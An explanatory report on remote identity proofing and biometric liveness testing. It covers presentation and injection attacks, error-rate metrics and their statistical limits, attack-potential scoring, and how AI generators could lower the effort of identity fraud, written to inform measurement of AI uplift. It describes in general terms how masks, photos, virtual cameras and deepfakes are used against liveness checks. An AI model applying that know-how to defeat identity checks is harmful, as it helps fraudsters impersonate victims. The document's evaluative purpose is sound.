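# What biometric liveness testing teaches about measuring AI uplift to identity fraud

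## How remote identity checks work and where liveness testing fits

Remote identity verification means establishing who someone is without meeting them. Banks use it to open accounts, and governments use it to give people access to benefits and other services. The applicant photographs an identity document and their own face, usually with a phone, and software checks whether the face matches the document. Banks also use voices, mainly to recognise customers who call. Since the organisation controls neither the room nor the device, an applicant can show the camera a mask or a photograph of somebody else. A liveness check is an automated test of whether a face or voice comes from a real person present at the time of capture. Laboratories test these checks by attacking them with copies, masks and synthetic media and counting how many attacks succeed.

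AI risk researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much access to an AI system raises an attacker's success rate or cuts the time and cost of an attack. They can learn from liveness testing, where laboratories have long measured attacks against working defences, and where some defences that passed the tests later failed in use.

### Opening an account by phone

Ana wants to open a bank account through an app. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) calls the process of checking who she is "identity proofing". The guidelines, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are mainly for federal agencies, but private firms may follow them too. Under the guidelines, the service collects enough evidence to single out one person, confirms that the evidence is genuine, and then confirms that the applicant is the person the issuer gave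 it to.

Ana starts by photographing her driving licence. Software checks that the format fits the type of document, looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares any barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed text. The bank also checks her name, date of birth and licence number against an outside record, such as the issuing agency's. A passport would give the bank more evidence to check. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes a typical mobile workflow in which the phone reads the document's contactless chip, if it has one. Data on the chip can carry the issuer's digital signature, which the bank verifies cryptographically instead of judging a picture. Temoshok and colleagues require such a signature for their highest grade of evidence.

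Without a chip, the document check relies on a photograph, which captures less than an examiner can observe in person. An examiner who holds the card can inspect ultraviolet inks and feel raised elements, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, whereas a phone camera adds motion blur, uneven light and compression. The NIST guidelines require a test that the document is physically present, known as document liveness, but they allow automated systems to accept up to one fraudulent document in ten. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems in 2025, and only one met the target for keeping out fraudulent documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Remote identity checks therefore rely heavily on the selfie.

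The app now guides Ana's face into position and captures a portrait or a short video. Two pieces of software may work on that capture. One is the matcher, which compares her face with the portrait on the document, on the chip or in the issuer's records. Temoshok and colleagues allow a matcher to confuse two different people no more than once in 10,000 comparisons, and to reject the right person no more than once in 100. Matchers have improved very fast. Slides by Vemury (2022), in *Biometric and Identity Technology Testing and Standards Activities*, reproduce NIST measurements in which one developer's false rejections fell from 28% to 0.4% between 2017 and 2022. But face images "are not secrets," as Vemury notes, so an impostor may be able to get a good photograph of Ana, and a better matcher offers no protection against it because the photograph does look like her.

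The other piece of software is the liveness check. An active check requires the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, so an attacker has to produce the right response on demand. A passive check requires no action and examines the captured image or video for signs of a fake, often without the user's knowledge. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) draw this distinction in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, which tested only passive checks that run in software on ordinary pictures. Some devices add hardware, such as a depth sensor or flashing lights. A phone that flashes light onto a face provokes a response, but the check is still passive under this definition because the user doesn't have to do anything.

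After Ana passes, the bank still has checks to run that don't involve her face. NIST's guidelines require a search of death records, to stop people from using the identities of the dead. They also recommend checking whether her phone number has recently moved to a new device, how long her phone or email account has existed, whether her postal address is a known virtual mailbox, and whether the same device or location has produced an unusual run of applications. Once the account is approved, a notice goes to an address or phone number that the service has already confirmed, so that a victim of identity theft can object. If an applicant fails one of these fraud checks, a trained member of staff may review the case.

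A laboratory test that attacks only the liveness check measures one step in this chain. A fraudster who beats the liveness check may still fail the document or device check, and another may commit fraud without ever having to beat it.

### Recognising a caller

A telephone voice check is usually meant to authenticate a returning customer rather than establish who a stranger is. Ana already has her account when she calls the bank about it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) covers authentication and identity proofing in separate volumes for this reason.

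Ordinary identity documents don't include a voice, so the bank compares the caller's voice with a voiceprint, a numerical summary of speech it recorded from Ana earlier. A match means that the caller sounds like whoever enrolled. If a fraudster opened the account and enrolled their own voice, they will keep passing the check.

The bank also has less to examine on an ordinary call, because it receives sound over a telephone network from a handset it cannot inspect, with no app to guide the capture or examine the microphone. A recording played into the handset and synthetic speech fed directly into the call both reach the bank as audio on a line. Voice checks can be active or passive too. An active check may require the caller to repeat an unexpected phrase, while a passive one may analyse the caller's speech during a normal conversation with an agent.

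### Right person, live person, real sensor

When a bank reports that it has "verified" a selfie, it may be combining three questions: whether this is the right person, whether a live person is present, and whether the data came from the sensor. CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, treats the first as the job of comparison and the second as the job of liveness testing. The third needs its own controls, and Temoshok and colleagues require services to look for, among other things, virtual cameras, which are software that imitates a physical camera.

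Any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass. If someone holds a photograph of Ana up to a phone, the face matches and the camera is real, but the face is not a live person's. If a stranger uses Ana's licence with their own face, a live person is in front of a real camera, but the face doesn't match. If someone feeds an old, genuine video of Ana into the app, it shows the right person, alive and moving, but the footage didn't come from the phone's camera during the check.

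The middle question is broader than the word "liveness" suggests. The technical name for most liveness checks is presentation attack detection, or PAD. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) explains why that name is preferred, using the example of a person who wears makeup to resemble somebody else. That person is alive, so a test for life alone would let them through. The international standard that defines the vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023), therefore treats liveness detection as a subset of PAD.

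### Attacks and the frauds they serve

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays something false to the camera or microphone, such as a printed photograph held in front of a phone. The standard's term for a genuine user's normal use of the system is a bona fide presentation. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds false media into the data stream, for example by using a virtual camera to deliver a prepared video to a banking app. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices a virtual camera is hard to tell from the physical one. The defence against injection is called injection attack detection (IAD) and has its own, newer test standards.

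Testers sort attack objects into attack species. Objects made by the same method belong to the same species, even if they show different people. Paper photographs of fifty faces, all printed the same way, form one species, and silicone masks form another. Laboratories report results for each species separately because a system that stops every photograph may still accept many masks.

A generator is a model that produces synthetic faces, voices, video or documents, such as one that reads text aloud in a particular person's voice. The word "deepfake" describes how media was made but doesn't specify how it reached the system. Playing a synthetic video on a screen in front of the camera is a presentation attack, while feeding the same file into the data stream is an injection attack. A laboratory can therefore test deepfakes thoroughly by one route and learn very little about the other.

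The type of fraud is distinct from the method of attack. In impersonation, the fraudster poses as a real person; NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of someone using a stolen passport. The face match and the liveness check serve their expected purpose here, because the fraudster's own face is the wrong one and they have to present the passport owner's face instead.

In synthetic identity fraud, the fraudster fabricates evidence of an identity that belongs to no real person, so there is no victim to imitate. The face in front of the camera may be the fraudster's own, live and unaltered, and it may match the portrait on the forged document. Even a perfect liveness check would therefore add little, but the document check and the comparison with outside records can expose the fraud.

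The hardest case for biometrics is a real person who uses their own face to pass the check for an account that somebody else will control. Their document is genuine, they look like its portrait, and the camera is real. Some people do this knowingly, perhaps for money. Others are deceived, and NIST gives the example of a person who sends identity documents to an attacker posing as a potential employer. ISO/IEC states in a note to its definition of PAD that PAD cannot infer a person's intent. NIST's listed remedies for deception and coercion are mostly human and procedural: staff who can recognise distress, notices to a confirmed address, and the option of appearing in person.

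Other people want to avoid recognition, such as a banned customer who applies under a new name. Standards writers call them concealers, as opposed to impostors. Ngan and colleagues tested the detection of the two separately, but most other measurements in the field concern impostors.

NIST treats AI as a means of carrying out or scaling up these threats, rather than as a separate type of threat. That is a sensible way to divide the subject. A generator might make impersonation much easier but barely change fraud in which a person lends their face, so a single figure for "AI identity fraud" would mix quite different effects.

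### Who writes, runs and certifies the tests

The rules for testing come from ISO/IEC 30107, a four-part joint series of standards from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The parts cover vocabulary, data formats, testing and reporting, and mobile devices. Laboratories rely mainly on ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), which sets out how to measure a PAD system and report the result. Part 3 does not prescribe particular defences, and it covers only attacks at the capture device, not injection or the security of the whole system. Organisations that adopt the standard set their own pass marks.

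Accredited laboratories run the certification tests. The best-known certificate for selfie checks comes from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for online authentication. It launched its face verification programme in May 2024 (FIDO Alliance, 2024). By October 2025 four laboratories had joined: Ingenium Biometrics, TÜV Informationstechnik, Fime and BixeLab (Biometric Update, *BixeLab joins FIDO Face Verification program, certifies Aware*).

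FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Certification Process Overview* describes how a product gets certified. The vendor chooses a laboratory, signs a contract with it and works with it on a test plan, which FIDO must approve before testing starts. The laboratory then tests the product and sends its report to the vendor and FIDO, and FIDO approves it, rejects it or asks for clarification. The vendor can request the certificate and pay the fee only after FIDO approves the report. Because vendors choose the laboratory, laboratories face commercial pressure to favor them. FIDO's reviews of the plan and the report, and its audits of the laboratories, help counter that pressure.

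A FIDO certificate covers a product, while the Kantara Initiative, another certifier, assesses whole identity services against NIST's guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in July 2026 that Kantara's new criteria include injection attack detection.

US government bodies instead run open tests, in which many systems face the same attacks and the organisers publish the error rates, sometimes without the vendors' names. NIST's 2023 evaluation compared 82 algorithms from 45 developers on stored images. DHS ran its Remote Identity Validation Rally through 2025 with NIST and other agencies, as Biometric Update's *DHS S&T announces new remote biometric identity validation rally* reported. The rally had separate tracks for document checks, face matching and liveness checks. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometric Certification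 FAQ* notes that government tests like these do not lead to a certificate.

The tests also differ in how close they come to real use. Vemury distinguishes three types. Technology tests run one component on existing data, scenario tests put new volunteers in front of a complete system under controlled conditions, and operational tests measure a particular system in service with its actual users. NIST's 2023 comparison was a technology test, and FIDO describes its evaluation as a scenario test. An operational test comes closest to what a bank experiences, but it allows little experimental control, and a bank cannot count the fraudsters it never noticed.

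## What the error rates measure and what a score of zero proves

A liveness detector can wrongly accept an attack or wrongly reject a genuine user. Testers measure these errors separately, and they use a third rate when they attack the whole system, including the face or voice matcher. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's 30107 series, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines all three rates.

### Three rates and a threshold

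The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) covers attacks on the liveness check alone:

APCER = attacks of one species that the detector accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that species

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers genuine users:

BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks ÷ all genuine presentations

The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) covers the whole system:

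IAPAR = impersonation attacks of one species that the system accepts ÷ all impersonation attacks of that species

If a laboratory presents 150 printed photographs and the detector accepts three, the APCER for printed photographs is 2%. An attack counts towards the IAPAR only if the matcher also accepts it as the right person. If a liveness check accepts 20% of masks and the matcher then accepts half of those, the APCER for masks is 20% but the IAPAR is 10%, so one product's APCER isn't comparable with another's IAPAR. Older papers, such as *A database for face presentation attack using wax figure faces* (2019), call the full-system rate the "impostor attack presentation match rate", or IAPMR.

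A low IAPAR can also result from masks that don't look enough like the people they copy. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) therefore requires laboratories to check that each attack object is good enough to match the person it copies, for example by trying it on a system with no liveness check.

Detectors usually produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In NIST's 2023 evaluation, Ngan and colleagues had each algorithm return a number between −1, for a presentation that is certainly genuine, and +1, for a certain attack. Scores at or above a threshold T count as attacks. Both error rates then depend on T:

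APCER(T) = attack scores below T ÷ all attack scores

BPCER(T) = genuine scores at or above T ÷ all genuine scores

Lowering T makes the detector miss fewer attacks but reject more genuine users. At T = −1 it rejects everybody, which gives it a perfect APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%. Rejections of genuine users can rise sharply well before that point. On one attack type that NIST left unnamed, an algorithm missed 7% of attacks while rejecting 1% of genuine images. Reducing its misses to 1% meant rejecting 10.5% of genuine images.

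An APCER therefore means little without the BPCER at the same threshold. Busch recommends fixing the APCER and reporting the BPCER. "BPCER20", for example, is the BPCER at the threshold where the APCER is 5%, or one in 20. He advises against summary figures such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Some researchers still average the two rates. *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake irises, includes the average for comparison with earlier work, although ISO/IEC deprecated it in 2017. A bank would want to distinguish a system that accepts 20% of attacks and rejects no customers from one that stops every attack and rejects 20% of customers, but both have the same average.

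Testers must also decide how to score a system that gives no answer. Ngan and colleagues treated any failure to process an image as a detected attack, whether the image was genuine or fake, so failures lowered an algorithm's APCER and raised its BPCER. FIDO likewise does not count a failure to capture an attack as an error, because some systems respond to suspected attacks that way. ISO/IEC provides separate non-response rates, which let a reader distinguish attacks the detector recognised from those it never processed.

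### Why each species has its own rate

ISO/IEC illustrates the problem with averages by comparing two imaginary systems. A laboratory attacks each system with ten species of attack instrument, 100 times per species. System 1 stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth. System 2 stops 85% of the attacks from each species. System 1 looks better because it stops 90% of attacks on average, compared with 85% for System 2.

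An attacker who discovers the tenth species, however, can use it every time and always beat System 1. ISO/IEC therefore judges System 1 to be less secure than System 2, unless something else prevents attackers from using that species. The standard measures the worst case by the APCER of the most successful species at a given attack potential, meaning a given level of effort and skill. If all ten species require similar effort, that rate is 100% for System 1 and 15% for System 2.

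The differences between attack types are also large in real tests. One algorithm in NIST's evaluation, set to reject 1% of genuine images, accepted none of the printed or replayed photographs and 3% of the silicone masks. For three other attack types, which NIST did not name, it accepted 12%, 33% and 47%. The plain average of these five rates is 19%. Pooling all the images gives about 24%, because more than half of them belonged to a single type. The plain average depends on how NIST divided the images into types, and the pooled average depends on how many images of each type it had. Neither is close to the success rate an attacker with a particular object would have.

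Dividing attacks into species also takes judgement. NIST put printed photographs and photographs on a tablet screen into one category, although a detector might handle paper and screens differently. ISO/IEC notes that even objects made by the same method can have different success rates, because production varies and the people whose features are copied differ. The rate for one species is therefore still an average over different attacks, though a narrower range of them.

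### 900 attacks and no successes

In July 2025 iBeta, a testing laboratory in Colorado, attacked the liveness check of the iBar 600E, a device made by the biometrics company Iris ID and running version 2.4.2 of its FacePAD software. Borgstrom (2025), the laboratory's director of biometrics, describes the test in a public letter. The testers made their attack objects with simple, readily available methods, which corresponds to Level 1, the lowest of iBeta's three levels. Volunteers helped by providing high-quality photos and videos of themselves.

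For each species, the testers alternated one genuine presentation with three attacks until they had made 50 genuine presentations and 150 attacks, or until eight hours had passed. The device displayed "Live", "Fake" or "Undecided", and an attack succeeded only if the result was "Live". The testers made 900 attacks in all, equivalent to six species at 150 each. None succeeded, so the APCER was 0%. The letter doesn't include the BPCER, which is left to iBeta's final report, but the laboratory's pass rule allows it to be as high as 15%.

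The observed rate can be zero even when the true rate, the share of attacks that would succeed if testing continued indefinitely, is above zero. If each attack of one species independently has probability p of success, all 150 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. A species with a true rate of 1% would therefore score zero in about 22% of tests.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, which is the value of p at which a spotless record has only a 5% chance of occurring:

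(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) = 0.0198, or about 2.0%

The same calculation for all 900 attacks gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/900) = 0.0033, or about 0.33%

If n independent trials produce no successes, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. The approximation is good once n exceeds about 30.

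The three in the numerator depends on using 95% confidence. FIDO uses 80% when it tests how often a matcher confuses two people, which lowers the numerator to 1.61 and would lower the bound for 150 attacks with no successes from 2.0% to 1.1%. The 2.0% bound means that if the true rate were 2.0% or higher, at most one such test in 20 would end without a successful attack. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.0%.

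Some published results don't show this uncertainty. Ngan and colleagues estimated it with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed results and measures how much the rate varies among them. If the observed results contain no successes, neither can the new samples, so the table shows "0 ± 0". One of these entries is based on 207 images of silicone masks. Assuming the images are independent, the 95% upper bound for that entry is about 1.4%.

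Testers need many more trials to measure a small error rate with reasonable precision than to set an upper limit on it. Slides from NIST (2015) present a rule of 30, under which testers run enough trials to expect 30 errors. For an expected rate of 1%, that means 3,000 trials, 20 times as many as iBeta planned for each species.

The 0.33% bound applies to a mixture of six species in equal numbers, so it does not rule out a 2% success rate for one of them. If five species never succeed and the sixth succeeds 2% of the time, the success rate across the mixture is one sixth of 2%, or 0.33%. An attacker who knows this will use only the sixth species, so a bank that wants to know its exposure to the worst of the tested attacks should use the 2.0% bound.

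### Shared subjects, objects and testers

All of these bounds require independent trials. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), an edition of the general standard for biometric testing, presents the rule of three on the assumption that comparisons are independent and identically distributed. Laboratory attacks rarely meet that assumption.

According to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), a Level 1 test of liveness alone uses ten subjects. Borgstrom gives no number for the Iris ID test, but if iBeta used ten there too, copies of each subject's face accounted for 15 of the 150 attacks in each species. A detector that easily recognises a photograph as fake will probably recognise it again, so fifteen attacks with one face provide less information than one attack with each of fifteen faces.

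In the extreme case, all 15 attacks that copy the same person would always have the same outcome. The test would then contain only ten independent results per species, and the upper bound would rise from 2.0% to 26%. The truth probably lies somewhere between. Survey statisticians use this approximation for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per subject and ρ is the correlation between two trials that share a subject. With n = 150, m = 15 and a modest correlation of 0.1, chosen only as an illustration, the effective number of trials is about 62 and the upper bound is about 4.7%. A test in which every attack fails can't be used to estimate the correlation, because all the results are identical.

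FIDO's tests are structured similarly. Laboratories make one attack object per species for each of 15 subjects and use each object ten times, which again makes 150 attacks per species. When FIDO calculates how often the matcher wrongly accepts or rejects people, it allows for this kind of clustering by resampling whole subjects before resampling their individual trials. For attacks, however, it compares the raw count with its limit, so a face verification product can let through ten of the 150 attacks of one species and still pass. Even if those 150 trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 11%. FIDO responds to this sort of worry by saying that vendors aim for much lower rates than it requires because they don't want to fail by bad luck. That is plausible, but a reader who sees only that a product passed cannot tell how much margin it had.

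Using the same tester for every attack can also bias the result. ISO/IEC warns that another tester may achieve a higher or lower APCER with the same species, that training could raise it, and that different laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's rates. If a tester holds every photograph at an unhelpful angle, all 150 results are too favourable to the detector, and another 1,000 attacks by the same person would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. Other choices bias the result against the detector. Most fraudsters have to use whatever pictures they can find, but iBeta's *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters* explains that the laboratory uses willing volunteers because their photos and recordings make better attack objects, which makes the test harder to pass.

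### Species that nobody tried

Neither bound covers a seventh species. ISO/IEC argues that testers can't generalise from a sample of attack species as they can from a sample of people. A sample of people resembles the population in known ways, and adding more people shouldn't change the error rate much. With fake fingerprints, small changes in the thickness, moisture or mixture of materials are already enough to define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical analysis would need hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results still wouldn't apply to new materials.

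Even a random sample of six species would leave much uncertainty about the rest. Suppose iBeta had drawn its six at random from all those that attackers might use, and the test had shown for certain that the detector stops all six. By the same calculation as before, zero failures in six draws leaves an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, on the share of species that can beat the detector. But laboratories choose species for practical reasons, such as cost and how well they suit the system under test, and attackers look for species the laboratory left out. Testing more photographs wouldn't show whether the detector stops those species.

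### What repetition does to a rate

A fraudster who fails once may be able to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, in five attempts and 64% in fifty. FIDO uses the same formula for phones on which the owner has enrolled several fingers, since each additional finger gives a stranger another chance to match.

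Real attempts are not independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too high or too low. A 2% success rate might mean that one object in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. An attacker who kept presenting the same object would then have the same 2% chance of success after five attempts as after one. But attackers can learn from a rejection, and change the lighting or make a better object. If the chance of success rose from 2% on the first attempt to 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% on the next four, the chance of succeeding at least once would be 27%. A laboratory that gives its testers a fixed time and a fixed set of objects measures little of this learning.

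A limit on attempts restricts how many times an attacker can try and how much they can learn from trying. FIDO requires face verification services to allow no more than five transactions, but recommends that laboratories turn the limit off during testing, so the IAPAR applies to a single transaction. A transaction can include several attempts to capture a face, up to a maximum that the vendor specifies. Calculating an attacker's overall chance of success therefore requires knowing what counts as one transaction in that product.

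What the limit applies to also matters. If a service allows five tries per identity, an attacker with stolen data on 100 people has 500 tries. With a 9.6% chance of success per person, that attacker could expect to get into nine or ten accounts, even though each victim's risk is fairly low. Limits per device or network address work better against this, provided the attacker cannot easily change those too. If the detector has a high BPCER, a very strict limit will lock out genuine customers who needed another try.

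### What each rate takes as given

Each of these rates holds only for a particular threshold. In FIDO's tests, the vendor sets the threshold, and it must stay fixed throughout. Borgstrom's letter identifies the device, the software version and the demonstration app, but not the threshold. If a bank bought the same product and raised the threshold because too many customers complained, the 0% would no longer apply to the bank's system.

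The rates also apply only to the version tested. ISO/IEC cautions that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. The July result for the iBar 600E is for FacePAD 2.4.2. iBeta also lists a second letter for the iBar 600E, dated 30 December 2025, when the software was version 2.5.3.

Finally, APCER and IAPAR are conditional on a finished attack object of a named species. The denominator counts presentations, so the measurement begins after somebody has chosen the method, obtained the victim's picture and made something usable. FIDO's quality check removes unsuitable objects before the attacks begin, and its laboratories can replace objects that wear out. This is sensible when the aim is to test a detector, but a fraudster has to complete the earlier steps as well:

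chance of success = chance of producing a usable object × chance that the system accepts it

Suppose 10% of would-be fraudsters can make a usable object and the system accepts 2% of those objects. A would-be fraudster who makes one attempt then has, on average, a 0.2% chance of success. If an AI tool enabled 50% to make a usable object, but the objects were no more convincing, the average chance would rise fivefold, to 1%, while the laboratory would still measure an IAPAR of 2%.

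## How tests rank the effort an attack takes

APCER and IAPAR apply only once somebody has a finished attack object. Security evaluators rate the work of making and using that object with a separate measure called attack potential, which covers the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. *On security evaluation of fingerprint recognition systems*, a slide presentation, describes it as the minimum effort needed to create an attack and carry it out. When two methods achieve the same thing, evaluators use the easier one for the rating, and they rate an attack with several essential steps by its hardest step.

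### Scoring an attack

The measure comes from the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products. Evaluators score the time an attack takes and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. The total score determines the attack's level. The ISO/IEC 19989 series adapts the framework to biometrics. Its first part, BSI's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems*, leaves the detailed guidance on recognition and on PAD to two further parts.

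ISO/IEC (2025), a working draft of a standard on injection attacks, shows how the arithmetic works. Its points are not those of ISO/IEC 19989 and may change before publication, but it adapts a method that evaluators already use for smartcards. They score each factor twice. Discovery is the effort of creating the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it under real conditions. An invented attack by a specialist might score as follows:

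| Factor | Rating | Discovery | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than 25 days to develop, under 7 to repeat | 10 | 6 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke | 4 | 6 |
| Access to the product | Easy | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Human scrutiny during the attack | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | 20 |

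The combined score is 43. Under the draft, an attack that scores 10 to 19 points is Basic, 20 to 29 Enhanced Basic, 30 to 39 Moderate and 40 or more High. Anything below 10 gets no rating. If any factor is "not practical", for example because the equipment costs too much compared with what the attacker could gain, the whole attack counts as not practical, whatever its score.

The level determines which attacks count against a product. At the draft's Substantial level, a product fails if an attack rated Moderate or lower beats it and the evaluator can repeat the success. If only an attack rated High beats it, the product passes and the weakness counts as a residual risk. The whole evaluation at that level takes 25 person-days, so a laboratory is unlikely to build an attack that needs longer.

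One repeatable attack within the chosen level is enough to fail a product in a Common Criteria evaluation, however many other attacks the product stops. Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) call such an attack a "golden fake" in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a report from BEAT, a European project on biometric testing. A product can pass FIDO's certification, which uses a percentage as its pass mark, even if a few attacks per species succeed.

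### The cost of getting someone's face or voice

To impersonate Ana, an attacker needs a copy of her face or voice. The general Common Criteria factors don't cover this, so the BEAT project proposed adding access to the victim's biometric characteristics as a factor. ISO/IEC (2024), the Czech edition of the PAD testing standard, describes the proposal.

The injection draft gives no points for obtaining an ordinary photograph of a face or recording of a voice, because an attacker can find them online without meeting the victim. A sample that probably requires direct contact, such as one the attacker tricks the victim into giving, adds four points in each phase. One that requires special equipment and the victim's full cooperation adds eight. Guidance from the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL) on evaluating fingerprint smartcards leaves out the case in which the victim's fingerprint is publicly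 known, whereas a victim's face normally is publicly known.

The FIDO Alliance makes finer distinctions. A face photograph from social media belongs to Level A, the lowest of its three levels. FIDO places replayed videos at Level B because videos of a particular person are harder to find. Level C attacks may need three-dimensional information about the face. For voices, Level A requires only a recording of any words, Level B includes recordings of a specific passphrase, and Level C includes synthesis from long, high-quality recordings.

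These distinctions assume that the attacker has to find the material, but an attacker who can generate a moving face from one photograph no longer needs to find a video.

### Levels that share names but not definitions

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines no levels of attack difficulty. Its "levels of evaluation" refer to the part of the system under test, which can be the PAD component, the capture system, or the full system including the matcher. The standard recommends the 19989 series for attack potential and mentions FIDO's three levels only as an example. If a vendor advertises "ISO 30107-3 Level 2", the number comes from a laboratory's own scale.

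FIDO started from the BEAT factors and dropped two. It assumes that an attacker can easily buy the product, so knowledge of it is public and access to it is easy. It also ignores the difference between discovery and exploitation. Four factors remain:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, including making the attack | Up to one day | Up to seven days | More than seven days |
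| Expertise | Layperson | Proficient | One or more experts |
| Equipment | Standard | Standard or specialised | Specialised or bespoke |
| Access to the victim's biometric data | Immediate or easy | Moderate | Difficult |
| Examples for faces | Photo on paper or a screen | Replayed video, paper mask | Silicone or 3D-printed mask |

FIDO rates an attack by the highest level that any one of these factors reaches, rather than adding the factors together. An attack that a beginner could finish in an afternoon is still Level B if it requires a video that is moderately hard to get. The levels limit time but set no overall budget, and the section on faces describes some tools as "inexpensive" without giving a price. FIDO's certification tests use six species from Level A, eight from Level B and none from Level C.

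iBeta numbers its levels 1 to 3. Its first two levels restrict both the time and the money available for an attack, and Level 3 relaxes those restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta’s biometric presentation attack detection testing levels up*, a sponsored article from June 2025 that gives no figures for the limits. Level 3, so far available only for faces, includes custom-made, highly realistic masks, and the tester has time to adapt the lighting and surroundings to the product. FIDO would probably place such masks at Level C, outside its certification tests. Yoti became the first company to pass iBeta's Level 3, as Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness* reported in January 2026.

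Similar time limits may cover different work. In iBeta's Level 1 test of the Iris ID device, testers had up to eight hours per species to present the attacks, whereas FIDO's one-day limit includes making them.

DHS sorts attacks into classes A to C. A DHS Class B attack doesn't necessarily take the same effort as a FIDO Level B attack, even though the letters match, so a comparison has to start from the attacks in each class. At BixeLab, Levels 1 to 3 cover presentation attacks and Level 5 covers injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium*. A higher BixeLab level can therefore mean a different route into the system as well as a harder attack.

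### Linking the success rate to effort

An effort level doesn't show how often an attack works. ISO/IEC combines effort and success in the APCER at a given attack potential:

APCER at attack potential AP = the highest APCER among tested species that require AP or less

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector and uses FIDO's letters to rank effort. The most successful species at each level gets through 1% of the time at Level A, 4% at Level B and 30% at Level C. These rates are the detector's APCER at each level. APCER can never fall as the level rises, because an expert can also use a beginner's methods.

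The 1% figure matters most to a bank that expects mostly opportunists, but a bank protecting accounts worth weeks of an expert's time should plan for the 30%.

The calculation assumes that attackers choose the most effective method within their means. ISO/IEC points out that attackers who know less than the laboratory, and choose at random or use whatever is easiest to make, will succeed less often. The standard requires laboratories to report the APCER for each species, but reporting it by attack potential is optional. A reader may therefore know the rate for every species but not which attackers could achieve it.

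### When a beginner can do a specialist's work

Suppose a new generator lets a beginner carry out the specialist's 43-point attack. Preparing it now takes less than a day, and repeating it takes less than an hour. The attacker needs only ordinary equipment and a photograph from the internet. Under the injection draft, the attack's score falls to 1.

If the fake media is no more convincing than before and the detector hasn't changed, the attack's success rate stays the same. But a product that passed at the Substantial level, with this attack as a residual risk, would now fail.

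The APCER at a given attack potential changes too. If the species with the 30% success rate moves from Level C to Level A, the detector's APCER becomes 30% at all three levels, although every species gets through as often as before. The fingerprint presentation assumes that easier attacks happen more often, so this fall in required effort, which is one form of uplift, could raise the bank's losses.

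A less capable tool might replace only the expertise. Under the draft, needing a layperson instead of an expert lowers the attack's score by nine points, from 43 (High) to 34 (Moderate), which would be enough to turn the product's pass into a fail. Under FIDO's rule, the attack would stay at Level C if it still took more than a week or required bespoke equipment. FIDO's rule suits cases where lacking one requirement stops the attacker, while the draft's sum makes more sense if attackers can make up for a lack of skill with time or better equipment.

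In August 2023, version 3.1 of FIDO's requirements added deepfake videos to Levels A and B. In the current text, a video is Level A if a cheap, readily available tool can animate the face from a single photograph, and Level B if such a tool needs several photographs or video frames. Videos from more sophisticated tools are Level C. At all three levels, the tester plays the video on a screen in front of the camera, because FIDO's PAD tests don't cover injection.

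The Level C section also mentions animating a single picture with "sophisticated computer vision". That wording overlaps with Level A and may date from a time when this required a specialist.

Certification tests stop at Level B, so the 2023 change made deepfakes eligible for them. But FIDO lists species as examples, and the laboratory chooses among them with FIDO's approval, so a certificate issued after August 2023 doesn't by itself prove that anyone tested a deepfake. The change is also weak evidence of how much easier these attacks had become, because FIDO's revision history records the decision but not how long beginners took or how many succeeded.

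### How far to trust a rating

Evaluators have to decide whether an attack requires a proficient person or an expert, and they can disagree. FIDO's requirements place voice mimicry at Level B in one table and at Level C in another.

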